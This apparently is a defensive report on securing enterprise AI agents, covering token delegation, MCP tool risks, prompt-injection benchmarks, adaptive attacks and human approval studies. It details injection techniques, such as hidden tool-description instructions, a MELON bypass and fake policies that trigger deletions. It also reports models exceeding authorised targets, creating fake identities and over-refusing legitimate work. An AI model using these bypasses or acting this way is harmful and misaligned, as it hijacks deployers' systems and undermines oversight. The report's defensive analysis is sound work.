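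Limiting the patching agent described earlier to the employee's rights would have stopped it from deleting the firewall logs. But most employees have access to far more than any single task needs. Agents that run on an employee's own computer, such as coding assistants, commonly act with the user's rights. NIST points out that these agents are hard to include in a central register and often keep long-lasting credentials in local files. It recommends running them in a sandbox or a hardened software environment.

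Each condition the company adds narrows the agent's delegated rights. The procurement agent might be able to order from 40 approved suppliers, but the buyer using it handles only safety equipment, which comes from six of them. If today's task is to reorder gloves from one of those six, an agent hijacked during the task can place orders only with that supplier. IMDA's general rule is that users should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves.

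Investigators can tell who acted from a log that names the agent and the buyer, but to work out why, they also need the original request and the text the agent read.

### How delegation works, step by step

Delegation usually relies on tokens, which are pieces of data that a program presents in place of a password. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens and limiting what they allow. MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents, according to the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

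Suppose a buyer asks the procurement agent to reorder gloves, and the agent needs a delivery slot from the warehouse agent. With current standards and some that are still in development, the company could arrange the work like this:

1. **Identify the agent.** The procurement agent's software proves which agent it is, using a cryptographic key that no other agent has. SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs such identities, is one way to do this.
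2. **Issue a token.** The buyer logs in and approves the request. An authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, creates one that names the buyer, the agent and the purchasing system. It expires in 15 minutes.
3. **Narrow it to the task.** Older systems might grant a general right to place orders. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the token specify an order for gloves, from one supplier, for up to $900.
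4. **Check it.** The purchasing system confirms that the token is genuine, current and meant for that system. It also confirms that the sender holds the matching key, which another extension, DPoP, makes possible. The gateway then applies its usual checks to the order.
5. **Pass on part of the authority.** The procurement agent does not hand over its own token. It exchanges the token for a new one that lets the warehouse agent read the delivery calendar for five minutes. The new token records that the authority came from the buyer through the procurement agent.
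6. **Let it expire.** Both tokens stop working without anyone having to remember them.
7. **Revoke it early if necessary.** If the agent misbehaves, the company disables its identity, refuses it new tokens and cancels those it has already passed on.

The check in step 4 matters because many credentials work for anyone who holds them. An API key is a fixed code that a program sends to use another service. NIST warns that such a key does not prove who is sending it and often gives broad access. People also leave API keys in configuration files and logs. Microsoft, which sells identity products, reports that it already sees abuse of shared secrets such as API keys where companies use agents. Bearer tokens also work for anyone who holds them, and Microsoft expects abuse of these to come next. With DPoP, a thief cannot use a stolen token without the key tied to it.

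A cancelled token may keep working until it expires, because the receiving system can often verify its signature without contacting the server that issued it. A thief might therefore be able to use the manufacturer's token for up to 15 minutes, compared with up to 90 days for a 90-day token. Revocation also cannot recover data that the agent has already sent elsewhere. Short-lived tokens make agents more dependent on the authorisation server. An agent that works an eight-hour day needs at least 32 tokens of 15 minutes each, and if the server fails, every agent that relies on it will stop within 15 minutes.

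Some proposals tie an agent's identity to the software it runs. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity linked to facts that other systems can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. Systems would check both at every critical operation. If someone altered the agent, the signature would no longer match and the agent would lose access.

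That protects against tampering with the agent but not against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is still running the right code and model. It is also hard to apply to a model used through a vendor's service, because the company may have to rely on the vendor to say which version is running.

### What the standards do not settle

The glove order is an easy case because one buyer made one request. IMDA points out that current authentication systems are typically designed for a single, unique individual, and have difficulty when an agent serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the IT supplier Infosys, also notes that an agent may act for several people or systems within a single task.

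Suppose three employees ask for supplies and the agent combines their requests to get a discount. If it uses only the rights all three share, it may be unable to place the order. If it uses all the rights that any of them has, one employee may benefit from another's authority. The manufacturer could have the agent keep the orders separate, each with its own token, but it would lose the discount. Or it could have a buyer approve the combined order and delegate the authority for it, which takes some of the buyer's time.

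Standards developers are working on these problems but have not yet agreed on an approach. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, compares three proposals for authorising agents. Two share the name AAuth, though different people developed them independently, and one of these would extend OAuth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing the third, AIMS.

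Companies can control agents' access before a single standard wins out. NIST argues that businesses can already issue short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions and work only for a named system, and that many agents can use the methods companies already have for delegating access. The unsettled questions mostly involve long chains of agents and agents that work across company boundaries, so a company can avoid some of them by keeping its chains short.

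### NIST's concept paper and what has followed

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026. It proposes a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds working examples of security systems from commercial products. The project would cover five areas:

- **Identification:** how access systems can tell agents from people, and manage what each agent may do.
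- **Authorisation:** how to grant rights to agents and enforce them.
- **Delegation:** how to link an agent to the user it acts for.
- **Logging:** how to connect each action to the agent that took it.
- **Data flows:** how to record where prompts and other inputs came from, so that the company can take their source into account before an agent acts.

The main planned result is a practice guide with example systems and the lessons from building them. The paper suggests three settings, in which agents help with office work, analyse security information, or develop and release software. It considers existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems, which could help a company withdraw an agent's identity everywhere at once.

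Much of the paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions, including how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to treat information that an agent has combined from several sources. An employee might have permission to see each of ten figures but not the conclusion someone could draw from all ten. Separate permissions for each source would not cover this case.

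The project would initially exclude agents from untrusted outside sources. This makes it more manageable, since a company controls its own agents and systems, but the manufacturer may soon encounter outside agents. If a supplier's sales agent contacts the procurement agent, for example, the manufacturer did not issue the sales agent's identity and cannot inspect how it works.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a NIST conference session held in November. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, a collection of online resources, and two posts on agent identity, including the August post on poor practices. NCCoE still invites comments on a rolling basis and has yet to publish a draft project description, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page. Companies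 therefore have a clear account of the problems, but not yet the tested examples the project is meant to produce.

More general guidance on tokens is further along, and it matters here because an agent's token needs the same protection as any other. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise US government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

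### Tool descriptions and look-alike tools

Companies use identity controls to establish who is making a request. They also have to decide what their agents may connect to, because a connected tool may be faulty or malicious.

An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools, with each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The agent's software passes this list to the model, which uses the descriptions to choose a tool. Whoever writes a description can therefore hide instructions to the model in it. These instructions may affect every task for which the tool is available, even if the agent never calls the tool, whereas instructions hidden in an invoice affect only the tasks in which the agent reads that invoice.

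A tool's description can mislead an agent even if it contains no instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A supplier that called its price-comparison tool "the most accurate and complete source" might win more of the procurement agent's business even if its prices were no better. The guidance also describes "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool with the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name.

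The text that tools return can also contain instructions. MCP has a feature called elicitation that lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST notes that this is useful for clarifying what the user wants, but that someone could also use it to ask for a password. The MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but a malicious server can ignore the warning, so the company has to block such requests in its own software or teach users to refuse them.

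### Controls on connections

Several controls can reduce these risks, and each leaves a gap that another may cover.

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Registry and allow list** | Connections to unknown or look-alike tools | An approved tool that becomes malicious later |
| **Pinned version** | Unnoticed changes to a tool the company has installed | Flaws already present in that version |
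| **Description check** | Hidden instructions and sales language in a tool's description | Instructions in the tool's results |
| **Narrow credentials** | Use of the tool's access for unrelated purposes | Misuse of the access that the tool does need |
| **Connection gateway** | Unapproved or unrecorded traffic | What the tool's supplier does with data it has received |

A registry of tools works like the registry of agents described earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to check where each outside component comes from, record it, and restrict agents to approved tools and versions. They also recommend asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. If researchers later find a flaw in a component, the company can look up which agents are exposed.

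Approving a specific version matters because a tool can change after the review. Some tools also load new software packages while they run, so the company may not have inspected all the code that runs. Pinning a tool keeps it at the approved version until someone approves a new one, but this delays security updates, so the company needs to review updates promptly. Pinning works poorly for a server that the supplier operates, because the supplier can change the code behind the same web address. The company can save a copy of that server's tool descriptions and block the connection if they change, but this check cannot detect changes that leave the descriptions the same.

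The six agencies recommend putting tool descriptions into a standard format without persuasive language. The manufacturer could go further and write its own, replacing a supplier's paragraph of advertising with "Returns the current list price for a product code." The model would then choose between tools using text that the company controls. Writing the descriptions in-house is practical for 20 tools but probably not for 2,000.

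A connection gateway enforces these decisions in one place. All traffic between agents and outside tools passes through it, so it can refuse servers not on the allow list, remove data that should not leave the company and log each exchange. It can also hold the credentials for outside services and add them to approved requests, so a hijacked agent cannot reveal them. The six agencies advise that agents and services authenticate each other, so that the agent can also confirm the service is genuine.

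Tools may operate outside the boundary that a company monitors, according to Australian Signals Directorate guidance. When the procurement agent sends a list of products to a price-comparison service, the gateway can record the list, but not whether the service stores the data or sells it to a competitor. To protect the data, the company depends on its contract with the service and on sending as little as possible. A gateway is also an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it may obtain every credential it holds.

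### Which control would have mattered?

The six agencies' guidance describes two invented scenarios that call for different controls. In one, a company's customer support agent uses a scheduling component from another supplier. The company grants the component broad access at start-up without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses authorisation decisions that the system had stored earlier, and reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds.

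Narrow credentials would have helped most here. A scheduling tool needs to read and change appointments, so a token limited to appointments would have done its job without giving access to account management. Checking authorisation at each request would have removed the advantage of the stored decisions, and separating the agents would have made it harder to get from support to refunds. An allow list would not have helped, because the company had chosen the component.

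In the other scenario, a group of agents chooses its own tools. A small fault makes the agents repeat work until the system is overloaded, and during the overload one of them selects a malicious or badly configured outside tool. The tool returns harmful instructions, which spread because the agents trust one another. An allow list that excluded the tool could have prevented the connection. If the tool had already passed review, the company would have needed checks on its responses and on messages between agents.

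Restricting an agent to approved addresses is not always enough either. In the Claude Cowork flaw described earlier, the allow list controlled which address the data went to, but the credential determined whose account received it.

### How many connections should a company allow?

Every third-party tool adds a supplier that an attacker might compromise. If, for illustration, each tool had a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 10% with five tools and about 33% with 20. Checking tools more carefully lowers each one's risk, but removing unneeded tools is often cheaper.

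By default, MSD confines a vendor's agent to that vendor's own product. One reason, according to IMDA, is that the frameworks for connecting different vendors' agents are still immature.

The restriction rules out some of the most useful work. An agent confined to the manufacturer's purchasing software could prepare an order, but it could not first check the warehouse system for spare stock. The manufacturer could allow only that connection, with read-only access to stock levels, but would need to test the two systems together before relying on the result.

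## How much protection do controls on the model give?

An agent with its own identity and a short list of approved connections still reads text that outsiders wrote, and its model still decides what to do next. Model controls, such as safety training, system prompts and classifiers, are meant to improve that decision. The best models now resist nearly every attack in many standard tests, but they do much worse against attackers who keep revising their text.

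### Which controls a deployer can change

A deployer can choose, instruct and check a model, but usually only the developer can train it.

| Control | The developer's part | The deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of model** | Offers models with different abilities and safeguards | Compares test results and picks one, unless a vendor's product fixes the choice |
| **Safety training** | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore injected instructions | Very little, unless it runs an open model that it can retrain |
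| **Ranking of instructions** | Trains the model to put the system prompt above the user, and both above tool results | Puts each instruction in the right place and labels outside text |
| **System prompt** | Writes one for its own apps | Writes one for its own agent |
| **Classifiers** | Runs some on its own service | Adds others on inputs and outputs |
| **Judging model** | Supplies models that can do the job | Decides what the judge sees and what happens when it objects |
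| **Version testing** | Publishes results of general tests | Runs its own tests before switching |

A model that ranks instructions by source should treat "send us your price list" in an invoice as part of the invoice, because text from a tool has the lowest rank. But the model follows this ranking as a learned tendency, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such mechanisms "probabilistic at best".

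Choosing a model can also mean choosing its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

The system prompt is the quickest control for a deployer to change. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better in the claude.ai app, whose system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A company that builds its agent through the API should therefore write its own safety instructions, though these will not stop a persistent attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret in the test, the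 first two within ten rounds.

A deployer can also run its own classifiers. OpenAI publishes two downloadable models, gpt-oss-safeguard, that label content according to a policy the user writes. The manufacturer in the earlier example could use one to flag supplier messages that ask for a change of bank details. However, false alarms can outnumber the attacks a classifier catches. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside documents a day and one carries an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents would raise about 11 false alarms for each attack it caught.

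A judging model checks what the agent has produced or proposes to do. Given a buyer's request and the agent's proposed order, it might flag 400 pairs of gloves as too many for a team of ten, an error that a spending limit would not catch. IMDA describes a system from the Singapore company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires. A judge checks that each answer addresses the question, matches the evidence and contains nothing made up. The agent revises any answer that fails, and the system ends the run if the answer has not passed after three rounds.

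When Cyber Sierra's agent drew on expired documents, the team did not rely on the judge to catch them, but recorded each document's version and expiry date so that the system would supply only current ones. In Pan and Hou's test, described earlier, the rate of unreviewed high-risk operations fell much further once a reviewing model was added to the gateway. This gives some measure of what a judge adds, although nobody in the test was trying to fool the reviewer.

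### What developers report about prompt injection

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. VentureBeat, the firm Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported these figures from cards published this year:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
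|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Operating a screen, 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Coding, attacks that adapt | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
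| **Claude Opus 5** | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Attacks hidden in content the agent reads | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Opus 4.6 was far easier to hijack when it operated a screen than when it wrote code, so a company needs results for the kind of agent it plans to run. A single attempt on the screen-operating agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, that figure would have reached 86% after only ten. The model was probably very hard to hijack in some scenarios and easy in others, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular task.

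A score of zero also leaves some doubt, because no successes in 129 scenarios is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% for attacks like those in the test. Each developer also designs most of its own tests, so the rows are hard to compare. Gray Swan's test is an exception, and on it the attack success rate fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5.

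Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, noting that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

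### Attackers who adapt

The tailored attacks mentioned earlier come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They attacked each defence with a method they expected to work against it, and broke most of the twelve.

In each round of one search method, a language model proposed variations on an attack, software scored the results, and the more promising attempts became the basis for the next round. Other methods trained an attacking model by trial and error or used the target model's internal calculations. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to break the defences.

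| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of attacks that adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| **Training** | MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| **Classifier** | PIGuard screens text for injected instructions | 71% |
| **Hidden check** | MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

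The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other three classifiers did worse than PIGuard, with attacks succeeding more than 90% of the time.

Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. In one, a supposed company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file. A classifier is unlikely to flag this, because real companies have odd rules too. Repeating the user's request to the model doesn't help either, because the text presents the deletion as part of that request.

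Attackers also got past MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call must have come from the tool results, so MELON flags an attack. The attackers added a note to their malicious instructions telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore them. The agent then followed the instructions on the first run but not on the second, so MELON missed the attack.

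On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded on every case. Nasr and colleagues also warn that attackers can fool models that grade outputs for safety, which should concern companies that depend on such models.

The conditions favored the attackers, who could use a great deal of computing power and could judge from the classifiers' confidence scores how close they were to succeeding. Some of the target models were also much weaker than today's. The researchers still saw value in classifiers, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

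### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Developers can study the attacks in a fixed test and train a defence on them, but a real attacker studies the defence and then writes a new attack. Attackers also look for the weakest case, so a defence with a good average score offers little protection if one kind of message nearly always gets through.

Fixed tests also go out of date. In May, the security score of one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 91 to 73 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026). The model's published weights do not change after release, so F5 Labs had most likely made its test harder.

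*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. For example, an attacker could use a document to plant a false note in an agent's long-term memory, and the note could affect an unrelated task weeks later. A model could therefore score perfectly on every benchmark in the survey without being tested against this kind of attack.

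### What happens when the attacker is a strong model

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results from a large public contest run by Gray Swan. Contestants consistently found ways past the defences of leading models, but by this autumn, attacks saved from the contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether developers had solved the problem or whether the attackers had become too weak.

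The test used 100 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary task and an attacker tries to make it do something unrelated. In one, the agent books a chemistry tutor and the attacker wants it to record a blood pressure reading. An attack counted as a success only if the agent called the right tool with almost exactly the right details. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes, saw one another's best attempts and had up to 320 tries per scenario.

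| Target model | Scenarios resisted: weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Scenarios resisted: strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Scenarios resisted: strongest attacker, all tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| **Kimi K3** | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly secure until an equally capable model attacked it. A clean result therefore depends on the attacker's ability as well as the target's defenses, and it may not last once attackers get better models.

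The strongest attacker also succeeded more often when it could save strategies that had worked and reuse them in later scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacker in 35% of scenarios when it started with no stored strategies, and in 5% when it could reuse them.

These figures probably overstate the danger of a harmful action. The unwanted actions in the tests were harmless, so the models were probably less likely to refuse them than a request to send out passwords. Google's researchers also switched off the safeguards that normally surround Gemini. An attacker who hides text in a supplier's invoice rarely gets to see how the agent responded, let alone 320 times, but can buy access to the same model and test the attack there first. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely on hardening the model alone.

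*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks cheaply, suggests that deployers can reduce risk by making requests to the model specific. Attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague. "Deal with the emails from our suppliers" leaves the model to work out which instructions in those emails to follow, while "list the delivery dates in these three emails" does not. Some defences also remained effective against the attacks, especially those enforced by the surrounding system.

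### Choosing a model

Models' safeguards differ enough to influence which one a company buys. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of four leading models. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, used software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. They estimated what an attacker would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking.

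FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 for every field and $24 for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might spend less.

The comparison measures misuse by the user. It is directly relevant to a company that opens an agent to the public, since a customer might use the agent to plan an attack. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, where the user is honest and the hostile text comes from elsewhere. Tests like Gray Swan's are more relevant to a company protecting a purchasing agent.

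A capable model is not necessarily secure. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, found that the latest flagship models had average performance scores between roughly 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 16 (Grok 4.3) to 93 (Claude Sonnet 5).

### Reliability when nobody attacks

Models also make mistakes on ordinary work, and testing each task only once can hide them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), by researchers at Google, contains 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

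The gap means that the errors move around. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time but consistently right on only 86% of questions. Its errors, 3% of all answers, then fall on the remaining 14% of questions, and it gets each of those wrong about one time in five. (This treats the variants as if they were the same question, so the result is only rough.)

If those rates applied to the manufacturer's agent, which places 480 small orders a month, it would get about 14 orders wrong each month, or some 170 a year. Next month's errors would mostly be on different orders, so the company couldn't prevent them by listing this month's 14 and handling those manually. It would have to find out which kinds of orders sometimes go wrong and then watch all orders of those kinds, roughly 67 a month.

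Testing each case only once may miss failures that happen intermittently. If the agent fails on a certain kind of order one time in five, a single test has about a 20% chance of showing the problem, five tests about 70%, and ten about 90%. IMDA suggests making small changes to the inputs as well as repeating each test.

These rates may not carry over to office work. The exam uses questions chosen because models find them hard, and misperceiving images caused 73% of the wrong answers. An agent that reads orders as text may do better, but one that reads photographs of delivery notes could have the same weakness. The researchers found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

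### Testing a new version before switching

A newer model is usually better overall, but it can be worse at the task a company cares about. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably, but also refuses legitimate ones more often. A company whose security staff use the model to check their own network might find Sonnet 5 less useful. In F5 Labs' rankings, GPT-5.5 first appeared with a security score of 65, far below GPT-5.4's best score.

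An improvement on one test may not extend to another. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did. But independent evaluations in Astra's system card found that it attempted simulated attacks on maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities.

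Prompts can also stop working as intended when the model changes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists ways the model behaves differently from its predecessors, with sections on approvals and on instructions written for earlier models. A rule that made the old version ask before paying an invoice might make the new one ask too often, or might not make it ask at all.

The manufacturer can run the old and new versions side by side on the same requests before it switches. It should compare completed orders, forbidden actions, unnecessary refusals and resistance to planted instructions, and keep the old version available in case it needs to switch back. A small trial can miss errors. If the new version mishandles 3% of orders, a trial of 30 requests has a 40% chance of missing the problem, while a trial of 150 has about a 1% chance. Cisco, which sells security products, suggests blocking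 a release that does worse than the last one on the most important kinds of attack and content.

### What fixed rules cannot judge

Model controls perform poorly against determined attackers, but they can handle cases that no other control can. Where nobody can write an exact rule, a model can still judge whether a reply to a customer is insulting, or whether a request for "everything on this supplier" is a buyer's normal research. IMDA generally prefers fixed rules, but it says that safeguards based on a model can be most effective where a risk is hard to define, such as harmful content, which can take many forms.

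Model controls also reduce the number of hijacked runs that other controls, such as a gateway or a human approver, have to stop. If real attacks resemble Gray Swan's test, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% means about 64% fewer of these runs. Model controls also apply on attack routes that nobody thought to guard. In the *INFUSE* study described earlier, a defence built into the model protected a coding agent when two defences outside the model made no measurable difference.

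A developer can also try to decide in advance what a model should do when its task conflicts with its limits. THE Journal reported in September 2026, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that Microsoft had drafted a code for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

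Under that code, a procurement agent that could not fill a request within its limits would report the failure instead of splitting the order to avoid approval. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A deployer can put the same priority in a system prompt today, but would still need the purchasing system to check for split orders.

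## Do human approval and monitoring catch harmful actions?

A buyer has to approve the procurement agent's larger orders, but this protects the company only if the buyer reads them. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people who see many requests approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones. In the same test, an automated check caught far more of the dangerous requests but still missed some. An alarm is also useful only if it leads to the agent being stopped in time.

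### Forms of oversight

People and software can oversee an agent before it acts, while it works and after it has finished.

| Form of oversight | In the procurement example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | A buyer accepts or rejects a $3,000 order before the agent places it | People stop reading the requests |
| **Interruption** | A buyer sees the agent comparing the wrong gloves and halts it | Someone has to be watching |
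| **Review afterwards** | A buyer checks a sample of small orders each week | The harm has already happened |
| **Automated alert** | The purchasing system warns a buyer about ten orders in an hour | It covers only what someone thought to measure |
| **Monitoring by another agent** | A second model flags an order that does not fit the request | The second model makes mistakes too |
| **Stopping the agent** | Security staff cut the agent off from its model and tools | It cannot undo finished actions |

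Reviewing a sample of orders after they are placed is more likely to catch repeated errors than single ones. The agent places about 120 small orders a week. If two are wrong and a buyer checks 20 at random, the sample has about a 31% chance of including at least one of them. If the agent makes two such errors every week and the buyer repeats the check, the chance that at least one appears in the samples rises to about 77% over four weeks.

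### Which actions need approval?

IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery agent choosing a route twice as long as the median. Users may also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. A company can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance, but needs some form of monitoring to notice unusual ones.

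Tencent, the Chinese technology company, applies this approach to CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. CodeBuddy can write, test and deploy code, and its default permissions depend on the type of action:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| **Read files and folder lists** | No approval |
| **Change a file** | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| **Run a shell command** | Approval, which then lasts permanently for that project or command |
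| **Fetch something from the network** | Approval |
| **Call an outside tool through MCP** | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new server first connects |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. They might let an agent make routine file changes without approval in a prototype that has no live passwords, but keep the stricter rules for a project with access to customer data.

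The longest-lasting approval in the table applies to shell commands, which can do the most damage. Tencent's CodeBuddy partly makes up for this with a monitor that can ask for approval again, such as when an engineer has permanently approved a command that downloads a documentation page and a later version also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by telling the engineer that a database backup will not change the original data. IMDA's case study doesn't report how often engineers reject a command or how many bad ones they miss.

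### How people use approval requests

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If two requests in 400 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Many users stop the requests from appearing, which is more revealing than the approval rate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

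Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference is probably a matter of taste, since users may dislike a harmless plan.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops.

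Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical and says the same users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

The reasons people interrupt support the more sceptical reading. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically about safety. Timing also makes interruption unreliable. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to react. The longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes, which is longer than most people will watch a screen.

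The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the model detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently wrong.

### How often reviewers notice a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to find out how many dangerous requests people miss. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect because only the text had changed.

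The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Part of the explanation may be automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it is usually right. Fatigue may also contribute. The experiment can't separate the two, because each harmless request gives a reviewer another reason to trust the agent and also makes the work more tedious.

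Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own data at risk, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer with a live customer database would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were not subtle.

A tired reviewer adds little even as a second check after a classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

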